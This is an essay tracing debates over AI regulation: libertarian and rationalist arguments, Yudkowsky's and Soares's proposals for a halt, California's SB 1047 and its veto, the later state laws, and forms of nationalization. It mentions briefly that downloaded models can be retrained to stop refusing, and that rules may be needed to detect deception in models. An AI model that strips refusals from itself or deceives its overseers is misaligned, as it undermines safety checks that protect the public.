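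A day later he denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should be willing to strike with conventional weapons even if the other country threatened a nuclear reply, and should say so in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He admitted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

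### What had changed since 2001

In a 2001 passage that Hibbard quoted in his critique, Yudkowsky expected any AI regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He designed his 2023 proposal so that most of his old objections did not apply. Officials would have to find and count chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings, rather than judge whether an AI was Friendly. He also wanted to restrict computing power, whose growth he had taken for granted in 2001.

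He still believed the enforcement argument that a moratorium would fail if one country could ignore it, and he thought a plan that needed every country to volunteer was "impossible". He had once concluded from this that nobody should try a ban, but in 2023 he concluded that a coalition would have to impose one on countries that refused. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about a single black ball.

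Yudkowsky's technical forecast had changed more than his opinion of governments. In 2001 he had hoped that a small, careful team would build a Friendly AI first. By 2023 he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take another 30 years and that nobody had that long. In posts from 2022 that Grace quoted, he argued that if the leading companies held back, others would catch up within a year or two unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Within a year he was asking governments to attempt something close to that worldwide halt.

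He was encouraged to hear from friends that people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, often said that perhaps nobody should build such a machine. He called this a saner response than any he had heard from the industry in 20 years. But he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and he wrote that he expected everyone to die. He turned to governments because his preferred plan had failed, probably not because he had come to trust the state.

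### A libertarian case for stopping AI

Support for AI controls among people with free-market politics was puzzling enough that a 2023 LessWrong post was titled "Why libertarians are advocating for regulation on AI". Later that year, Soares argued that strict libertarians could demand a halt without making any exception to their principles.

Soares started from the saying that your right to swing your fist ends at another person's nose, and extended it to risk. He argued that a factory owner whose lead dust drifts into a neighbour's house should pay for the damage. Anyone who might cause more damage than they could pay for should carry insurance, because otherwise they keep the winnings from their gamble and leave other people with the losses. Soares regarded that as a form of theft, and thought AI companies were doing it to everyone alive.

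Under Soares's "apocalypse insurance", a company would pay people in advance for putting their lives at risk. Ordinary liability insurance would not help, because nobody could make a claim after the end of the world, so an insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing. Suppose a company imposes a 1% risk of death on 8 billion people, and each would accept payment at a rate of $1 million per life. The company would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, which is most of the world's output for a year. If the risk were one in a million, it would owe $1 each, or $8 billion, which the largest technology firms could afford. The rule would therefore stop a reckless project but permit a safe one. Soares would have set the price higher, because he also counted the loss of humanity's whole future.

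Soares was working within a libertarian tradition. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), accepted that people may prohibit some dangerous activities, though he thought they might owe compensation to those they restricted. Soares instead wanted those engaged in the dangerous activity to compensate the people they put at risk.

Soares thought that ideally no state would be involved, and people would refuse to trade with a company that did not pay. He didn't believe the world could organise such a boycott, so he supported a global shutdown enforced by states. He saw this as a last resort after years of technical research that had not worked, and he doubted that the shutdown would succeed.

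His argument shows why a company should pay for a risk, but not how anyone could measure it. He suggested prediction markets, yet a trader who correctly bet on the end of the world would never collect. If officials set the figure instead, the knowledge argument applies to them. Some libertarians also objected that a democratic government was unlikely to set it well, because a single voter gains almost nothing by studying the question. That is a good reason to expect a bad rule, but it does not give a company the right to impose the risk, so a libertarian who accepts the objection still has to propose another remedy.

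Libertarians who accept a role for the state in national defence can reach a similar position more directly. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes himself as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" but sees the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". For someone with that outlook, much depends on whether advanced AI is more like an ordinary product or an invading army.

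### How regulation could increase the danger

Some people who took the danger seriously thought regulation would make it worse. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn made this case in four short stories, published in 2023 as *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. 1a3orn meant the stories to illustrate patterns and did not expect them all to come true.

In one story, a safety researcher named Alice worries that her company's new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because an equity rule blocks the release until she fixes it. Congress wrote the rules before the technique that worries her was invented. In another story, a small group wants computing time for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator refuses, while approving huge training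 runs for big AI companies and military contractors that know how to fill in its forms. One character remarks that the agency follows procedures but has no goals, because the coalition that created it wanted incompatible things.

In the third story, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States into banning most AI research. Researchers move to India and Australia, China continues its own research, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that AI is in the hands of countries that care less about safety. In the last story, the government requires a license for models above a compute threshold, which eliminates freely available models. Three AI companies come to make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States, and in practice they govern the country.

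Together the stories cover all four arguments against state action, though in the last one companies end up with the power instead of a state. They are fiction, so they show only that such failures are possible, but 1a3orn offered some real parallels, such as the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, and an American environmental law that has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable ones. The third story is a strong objection to a ban by one country, but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky's proposal, which he framed as international for this reason. The last story is the most relevant to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023.

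Grace had answered that even ignorant regulators can cause delay. Alice's story is a reply to this. The rules delay the release of her model, but they also use up the time she would have spent making it safe, so whether delay helps depends on what people are free to do during it.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch, raised a related objection soon after Grace's essay. Artists were then campaigning for stricter copyright law to restrict AI image generators, and some of his friends wanted to support them only because it would slow AI. Barnett replied that AI progress needs computing power, data and better algorithms, and that blocking one of these affects what kind of AI people build as well as when. A strict copyright law might leave developers with only very old texts to train on and deprive safety researchers of useful data, while chips went on improving. When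 the restriction ended, progress might jump suddenly. He also feared that a bad system of rules would be hard to replace. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than about five years away, because people might then have to accept any delay they could get.

Grace acknowledged that if a careful developer can delay only for a limited time, it may be better to do so when AI is more advanced and safety researchers can study something closer to the real danger. An early pause could use up the developer's lead over its rivals before the extra time would help most.

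Delay could do harm even if it helped researchers solve the technical problem of aligning AI. To use invented figures, suppose that without delay researchers succeed 10% of the time, and every success leads to a good outcome. With delay, they succeed 20% of the time, but only a quarter of those successes lead to a good outcome. The overall chance of a good outcome then falls from 10% to 5% (20% × 25%), even though the rate of technical success has doubled. With the same 20%, a delay is worthwhile only if more than half of the successes turn out well.

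That fraction could fall if, for instance, the delay gave a dictatorship time to take the lead, or if the agency that enforced it kept the technology for itself. It could also rise if voters and legislatures used the time to prepare. The example does not show which is more likely, but it does show that a supporter of delay needs an opinion about who will hold power afterwards. Such opinions were largely missing from the earlier debate about whether alignment was solvable.

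### Did libertarianism make people ignore governments?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and the British government held an international AI safety summit that week. On 1 November, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that writers on AI risk had wrongly assumed "an inattentive humanity" that would do little until too late. He thought they had assumed this mainly because they expected a fast takeoff. In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement creating a self-improving AI, whose final explosion in intelligence would take weeks or hours. In that scenario, governments would have almost nothing to react to before it was over.

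Barnett expected AI to improve visibly over years and governments to regulate it more strictly as it did. He thought it 60% to 90% likely that by 2035 the United States would have sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He was more worried about careless laws, and gave the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when no copyright was infringed. Critics blame the act for discouraging research on cryptography.

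A commenter posting as JWS agreed the next day and put libertarianism first among four causes of the oversight. JWS wrote that the Bay Area rationalist scene was a "hive" of techno-optimistic libertarians who assumed that government "won't do anything", but later apologised for the tone and called the description an overly broad stereotype. The other causes were the slogan that politics is the mind-killer, the belief in very fast progress, and the habit of treating AI risk as a purely technical problem.

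Barnett replied that he broadly shared those political instincts and that they had led him to expect the opposite. He argued that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies by default, though not always thoughtfully. He quoted an old remark by Yudkowsky that regulators tend to be too cautious, because a few deaths visibly caused by a product count for more than many unnoticed deaths caused by the lack of one.

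Barnett had the stronger argument. A libertarian who thinks officials over-regulate should expect them to regulate AI, and Yudkowsky did expect it in 2000, when he made plans to move offshore or underground if they tried. In surveys, only about a quarter of LessWrong's members were libertarians. The forecast of a sudden takeoff is a much better explanation for why someone would leave governments out of a scenario altogether. Politics may have had an indirect effect by making people slow to question that forecast, but the comments give no evidence of this.

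Another commenter, SammyDMartin, suggested an explanation that did not depend on ideology or takeoff. By 2021 the danger seemed obvious to people in the community, and they took officials' inaction to mean that governments were incapable of acting, when most officials had not yet understood the evidence. Officials began to act within months of ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation. Harrison Durland was less impressed by the "political gesturing and talking" and worried that governments would weaken the measures or move on to the next crisis. President Trump revoked Biden's order less than fifteen months after it was signed, which supports Durland's caution, at least about American policy.

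### Converts and newcomers

Many signatures on a letter don't necessarily mean that a whole community has changed its mind, but Yudkowsky clearly changed his, from opposing regulation to demanding the strictest kind. Soares says he spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect government action to work, and only later turned to governments. Their institute, MIRI, changed too. Its listed publications for 2021 include a mathematical paper on inferring the order of events, while those for 2024 and 2025 include reports on verifying international agreements and on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI.

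Grace is harder to classify because, although she had known these circles for years, she said in 2022 that she had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI. She is better described as having reopened the question than as having switched sides. She reported that people had moved towards her view while she argued with them, which is evidence of persuasion, though only from the people she happened to talk to.

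Most of the famous signatories of the pause letter had not previously opposed regulation. Bengio became much more worried about AI in 2023, but he had never belonged to the Extropian or early rationalist circles or argued against regulation on libertarian grounds. Musk had been asking for regulation since the mid-2010s. LessWrong's 2023 survey showed that many ordinary members of the community were also newcomers. Some of the apparent change in opinion therefore came from a change in who was taking part.

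Some old Extropians had never accepted the original plan to build a Friendly AI before anyone could build a dangerous one. Wei Dai, the inventor of b-money and a veteran of the same mailing lists as Yudkowsky, has said that he argued against this race from the beginning.

Barnett and Yudkowsky both started with some libertarian sympathies, but they moved in opposite directions as their estimates of the danger from AI diverged. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote in April 2024 that several of his beliefs made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, which also gave him a commercial reason to oppose limits on AI.

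## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In late 2023, while forum commenters argued about whether governments would respond to AI at all, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was preparing legislation. He had been going to "A.I. salons" where researchers and activists discussed the technology, according to a New York Times report quoted in Scott Alexander's *SB 1047*. In February 2024 Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

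The law professor Kevin Frazier later said on Lawfare's podcast that the bill became a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, and that people who opposed it could expect to be less welcome there. In 2001, the community's best-known writer had rated regulation negatively.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Once a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. From 2027 a state agency could revise the number of operations, but the dollar figure would rise only with inflation. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would become responsible for the new version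 if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Like Bill Hibbard's draft rule of 2003, SB 1047 also had a threshold for speed. It covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's limit. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The bill required operators of such clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and be able to shut down their work.

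The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI committed with little human supervision, along with other harms as serious as these. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

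Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the plan with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

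The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing had cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of damages. In other cases the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply. The developer's basic duty was to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court would consider how good the developer's plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with its rivals' plans.

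SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a model at any stage, which made it much weaker than the licensing agency that Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

### Anthropic's two letters

Earlier drafts went further and would have created a Frontier Model Division inside a state agency to issue guidance and receive developers' certificates, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Developers would have had to sign those certificates under penalty of perjury and give "reasonable assurance" of safety, a stricter standard than reasonable care.

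Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, strongly influenced the changes to SB 1047. On 23 July 2024, the company told a committee chair that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024).

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill that passed in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division. | The division was gone, but a new nine-member board and an existing agency took over some of its work. |
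| Before any harm occurs, act only against companies that have no plan, lie about it or create an imminent danger. | Fines required harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation. |
| Count the quality of a company's plan when a court decides whether it took reasonable care. | Legislators agreed. |
| Remove the mention of perjury. | Legislators agreed. |
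| Stop requiring cloud companies to identify large customers. | The requirement stayed. |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident. | The limit stayed at 72 hours. |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules. | Legislators narrowed these rules but kept some contractors in. |

Anthropic's main objection was the knowledge argument, and it had better evidence than most people who make that argument. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety plan for the company, and the first product launch under the plan exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought that state officials, who had never built such a model, might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. It proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write its own plan, and the state would punish a bad plan only if it contributed to a disaster.

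On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between its own version and the original. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could act before any harm had occurred.

Commercial interest could explain either letter. Anthropic already had a safety plan, so a duty to have one would burden it less than a rival without one, and most of its amendments reduced what the state could do to Anthropic. Its letters also left a problem with deterrence unresolved. Amodei warned of serious misuse within one to three years, but a penalty after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent if the damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

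### Supporters and opponents

The strongest endorsement came from two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig. Lessig, a law professor, had been a leading critic of Barlow's belief that the internet would stay free if governments left it alone. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) defended the bill largely on the grounds that it was "remarkably light-touch". It required no license or permission, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not hold them liable for a disaster if they had been careful. The professors also complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI.

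After the veto, the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) listed other supporters, including more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several trade unions and many Hollywood artists. Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin had also praised the bill, although Buterin usually distrusts central authority.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, led the opposition. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener, after trading open letters with the firm that summer, said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent him a 14-page legal argument against the bill as it then stood. It used three of the four arguments against state action, claiming that the bill's new division would have too much discretion in a field with no agreed safety standards, that large companies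 could afford "armies of lawyers" while start-ups could not, and that developers would leave for other states or for China.

The firm also drew on the encryption fight. It compared the computing threshold to 1990s export controls that restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone, and the shutdown requirement to a back door in encryption, which criminals can use as easily as the police. Andreessen had dealt with export controls himself at Netscape, which he co-founded and which had to give foreign customers a browser with weaker encryption.

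The comparison with supercomputers is a fair objection to a threshold that counts only operations, but not to the $100 million condition, because no phone will ever contain $100 million worth of computing. The back-door comparison is also weak, because a back door lets outsiders read a user's secrets, whereas the final bill required a developer to be able to turn off its own machines. Andreessen Horowitz did have reason to fear for open-source AI, because a developer who released a model for anyone to download and modify could remain liable for what other people did with it. The firm, which managed more than $35 billion, also had money at stake because it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies.

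OpenAI (2024) objected on different grounds. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that national security was a federal responsibility and that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which covered a government safety institute, researchers' access to computing, and education. None would have put a duty like the one in Wiener's bill on OpenAI. Within seven months, the company was asking the federal government to override state safety rules altogether.

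Trade associations and free-market organisations, including TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, also asked for a veto. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they called the harms "theoretical" and the cost to California's economy "all too real". They were right that the harms were theoretical in 2024, since nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties, but the same objection would apply to any precaution against a disaster that has not yet happened.

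Supporters and opponents were therefore appealing to different parts of the libertarian tradition. Opponents defended the freedom to build without asking permission. Supporters answered that the bill preserved that freedom and relied on rules most libertarians accept, namely that companies should not lie to the public and that people who carelessly injure others should compensate them.

### Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

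Andreessen had stated his views much more bluntly in October 2023, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quotes his list of enemies, which included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle. He argued that free markets and technology drive an upward spiral that has lasted for centuries. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths an unbuilt AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

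Andreessen linked to two anonymous leaders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement had begun on Twitter the year before, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers want to develop AI as fast as possible and call their opponents "decels".

Effective accelerationists and the AI safety community both have roots in the techno-optimism of the 1990s. The reading list in Andreessen's manifesto includes Friedrich Hayek and David Friedman, whom Max More had also admired, and Virginia Postrel, whose book later influenced Helen Toner. Andreessen's confidence in markets and boundless growth would have fit the Extropian principles of 1996, and in 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The safety community kept the Extropians' expectation that AI would transform the world but, unlike effective accelerationists, lost their confidence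 that the result would be good. The two groups differ mainly in this forecast, though 404 Media pointed out that Andreessen also stood to profit if people believed his.

### "AI Regulation is Unsafe"

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) posed a more awkward challenge because he accepted that AI might be very dangerous. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on LessWrong in April 2024, he used public choice economics to argue that officials respond to harm inside their own borders and before the next election, while nearly all the harm from human extinction would fall elsewhere and later. He added that officials have strong reasons to build weapons and protect well-organised groups, so regulation would hold back useful applications of AI and leave military ones alone. He cited nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments stifled civilian power stations while racing to build bombs.

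SB 1047 supports him on this point. It defined a developer as a private person or organisation, so it did not cover an AI that a government trained for itself. Its safety duties also did not apply where they conflicted with a federal contract. A state has little power over federal agencies anyway, which strengthens his argument.

Tabarrok also doubted that lobbyists could control what they started. He recalled a Senate hearing where Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning to him that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

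A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone should prefer companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets reward foresight, giving the example of a farmer about to retire who will not exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. This incentive works for farms but not for catastrophes, because a company's value cannot fall below zero. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball considers a company worth $800 billion that releases a model that helps someone do $5 trillion of damage. The company could pay for at most 16% of the harm.

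Daniel Kokotajlo was frustrated that Tabarrok seemed to think supporters of regulation had never noticed its failures. He said their view was that regulation often misfires, but that a world that leaves advanced AI unregulated is "even more doomed". He also worried about regulatory capture. He feared that the rules then under discussion, based on testing models and reducing the risks found, would end up sparing the big companies that most needed to pause, and said this was part of why he had left OpenAI. He preferred rules that are hard to bend. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build a superhuman AI in secret. At most, all such research would take place in a single United Nations project.

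Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that he had seen almost nothing written about how captured regulation might increase the danger. He also rejected the reasoning from doom. He argued, borrowing from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that people who expect to lose should try not to "mess anything up", because their best hope is that they are mistaken about the world. He thought that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. In his view, the rules that would satisfy the more pessimistic group could lead to totalitarianism, or hand AI to governments that were worse than companies at making it safe.

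Matthew Barnett agreed and estimated how many deaths a delay would cause. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause has to raise everyone's chance of survival by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. This puts Andreessen's "murder" argument in a testable form. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause at the right moment would add at least ten points. Barnett thought the total risk was not much more than ten points, so he doubted that any single measure could reduce it by that much. The 0.7% is also a high estimate of the deaths from a one-year pause, since even a very capable AI would take time to end death.

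The concentration argument came up when a commenter, Rudi C, wrote that extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people who were "pushing for totalitarianism" had never lived under it. Wei Dai, the inventor of b-money, answered that he arguably had, and that his parents definitely had. He shared the libertarian fear of totalitarianism, but he thought advanced AI made it more likely, and he supported government action to pause AI partly to gain time to prevent it.

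Another participant, Orpheus16, suggested that the discussion reflected who had entered the field first. If the field had attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", people might now think it obvious that governments should decide, and anyone who wanted to involve companies at all might have to justify it. This is speculative, but it would explain why each side thought the other had the burden of proof.

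### Mowshowitz and Ball

Zvi Mowshowitz and Ball, who both dislike most regulation, had the most detailed argument about the bill. Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly reports on AI, had founded an organisation that campaigns to repeal restrictive American shipping and housing rules. Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, was the bill's most persistent critic.

In February 2024 Ball had warned that the first draft could outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz compared him to the boy who cried wolf, and said that critics always assume officials will enforce a law to the letter. Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024) that if officials do not enforce laws as written, everything depends on "whose discretion is decisive". He expected politics to decide as AI became more politically charged. He added that he and Mowshowitz largely agreed that housing and nuclear power were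 over-regulated, and that their real disagreement was over existential risk.

By August the draft was milder, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Mowshowitz pointed out that a company whose carelessness caused a disaster could already lose a ruinous lawsuit. He thought the bill mainly added transparency, because outsiders could read a company's plan and complain before anything went wrong. He warned opponents that if a disaster came first, they would like the resulting law far less.

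Mowshowitz persuaded at least one sceptic, Alexander. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Alexander joked that if the state senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green, but after reading Mowshowitz he decided that SB 1047 was "a pretty good bill". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also backed it in *In Support of SB 1047*.

Ball was not persuaded. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. He objected that the bill required compliance with safety standards that did not exist, and that the state's voluntary guidance would become binding rules. He also worried that courts might in effect hold open-source developers liable however careful they had been. Above all, he thought public policy should "react to known facts" and not to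 anyone's guesses about a young technology, including his own.

Anthropic had already answered the comparison with computers. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker cannot prevent such misuse. But a developer can train an AI to refuse, and Anthropic argued that developers therefore have a duty to try. This reply does not resolve Ball's worry about open models, since anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

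Ball had promised to change his mind if the evidence changed, and he did. By September 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was supporting California's next safety bill. He had been impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new bill was also weaker than SB 1047, which may partly explain his support. He still opposed ambitious early rules because regulation creates "path dependency": if a society guesses wrong about a technology, it may be stuck with the resulting rules. He made exceptions for transparency and whistleblower protection, which he expected to help in almost any future. He also wanted laws to cover companies based on their research spending, rather than models based on their computing. Research spending is tax-deductible, so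 companies already count it carefully and have no reason to understate it.

### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, though not on libertarian grounds. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged models by their size, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

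Taken at face value, this is an argument for regulating more models, or for regulating AI by its use, as Europe does. Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill's safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom had also begun by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he was clearly thinking about the industry's prosperity. The law he signed a year later still used 10^26 operations as its initial threshold.

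### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, writing that it still preferred federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the law as a way to both encourage innovation and protect the public.

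New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's.

| Law | Duties and penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Whistleblowers have legal protection. Fines go up to $1 million. | January 2026 |
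| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers have similar duties of disclosure and must also pay for an independent audit every year. | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic wanted in 2024 than SB 1047 was. It allows 15 days for incident reports, as Anthropic had requested, and legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which Anthropic had also requested. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. At the $20 billion a year that OpenAI expected to earn in late 2025, the company would bring in that amount in about 26 minutes.

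### How far the new laws met the objections

Disclosure largely answers the knowledge argument, because officials can check that a company has published a plan and told the truth about it without knowing what makes an AI safe. Illinois's audits may bring the problem back. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan without a theory of AI safety, but can't judge whether the plan was good without one. Ball and Andreessen Horowitz had both objected in 2024 that there was no agreed standard for making that judgment.

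The new laws also address part of the capture argument. They exempt small companies from the main duties, so compliance costs do less to protect large firms from newcomers. Basing coverage on revenue also moves some way towards Ball's idea of regulating companies instead of models. But capture can also weaken a law. The maximum fine fell by nine-tenths while the bill was in the legislature, which is at least consistent with this.

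SB 53 only partly meets Kokotajlo's test of whether the public would find out what companies were building in private. Legislators removed the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Companies instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential, so a few officials learn about the most advanced systems before voters do.

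The move away from liability is the hardest change to reconcile with libertarian principles. Nate Soares had argued in 2023 that people who endanger others should pay for the risk, and Anthropic's deterrence plan rested on a similar idea. The later laws dropped SB 1047's special rules on damages but kept the compulsory paperwork. Developers are still open to ordinary negligence suits, and a published safety plan may help a victim show what the company knew. But SB 53 gave less than SB 1047 would have to libertarians who care most about compensation for harm, and more to those who, like Ball and Andreessen, care most about the freedom to build.

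By 2026 Ball had come to a view close to Mowshowitz's 2024 warning. He still opposed almost all AI regulation and doubted that AI would kill everyone, but he thought the state would certainly intervene once models could help people attack hospitals and power plants, and that libertarians who denied the danger would then have no say in how it intervened. He proposed placing private institutions between the government and the leading AI companies to check the companies' work, which would give officials some control but not too much. He feared that without these institutions the national security agencies would try to keep the most advanced AI for themselves.

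## Nationalization and a single government AI project

Dean Ball feared that national security agencies would try to keep the most advanced AI for themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something close to this in June 2024 and thought it the least bad option. Bill Hibbard had proposed a government-only project in 2003, but few people outside two mailing lists noticed, whereas Aschenbrenner had readers in Washington. Within months, a congressional commission was recommending a Manhattan Project for AI. The idea divided people who wanted more supervision of AI companies, because some of them thought a single government project would be more dangerous than several competing firms.

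### Forms of nationalization

A government can control AI development without owning a company, and it can own part of a company without controlling it.

| Form | What the government does | What changes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Buys or takes all the shares. | Officials appoint the managers, decide what to build and can stop selling it to the public. |
| Partial ownership | Takes some shares, perhaps with board seats or a "golden share" that carries a veto. | The managers stay, but public directors may be able to block their plans. A small stake without a seat mainly changes who gets the profits. |
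| Contracts | Pays one company, or several working together, to build AI for it. | The company keeps its staff and shareholders, but its main customer sets the goals, deadlines and security rules. |
| Security clearances | Decides who may work on the most advanced models. | Managers can no longer hire freely, especially from abroad. Researchers work in guarded rooms, accept monitoring and cannot publish. |
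| Emergency powers | Orders a company to accept a contract, or takes control of the supply of chips. | The company has to serve the government before its other customers and may lose the means to train large models of its own. |

The most likely emergency power is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that a president could use the act to reserve most of the computing power that the largest models need. That would effectively ban training them outside the government's project, though shareholders would still own the companies. The Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, according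 to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

Outright seizure would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. A president who wanted control of AI would therefore probably start with contracts and orders, which a company can accept without anyone calling it nationalization.

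### Aschenbrenner's argument

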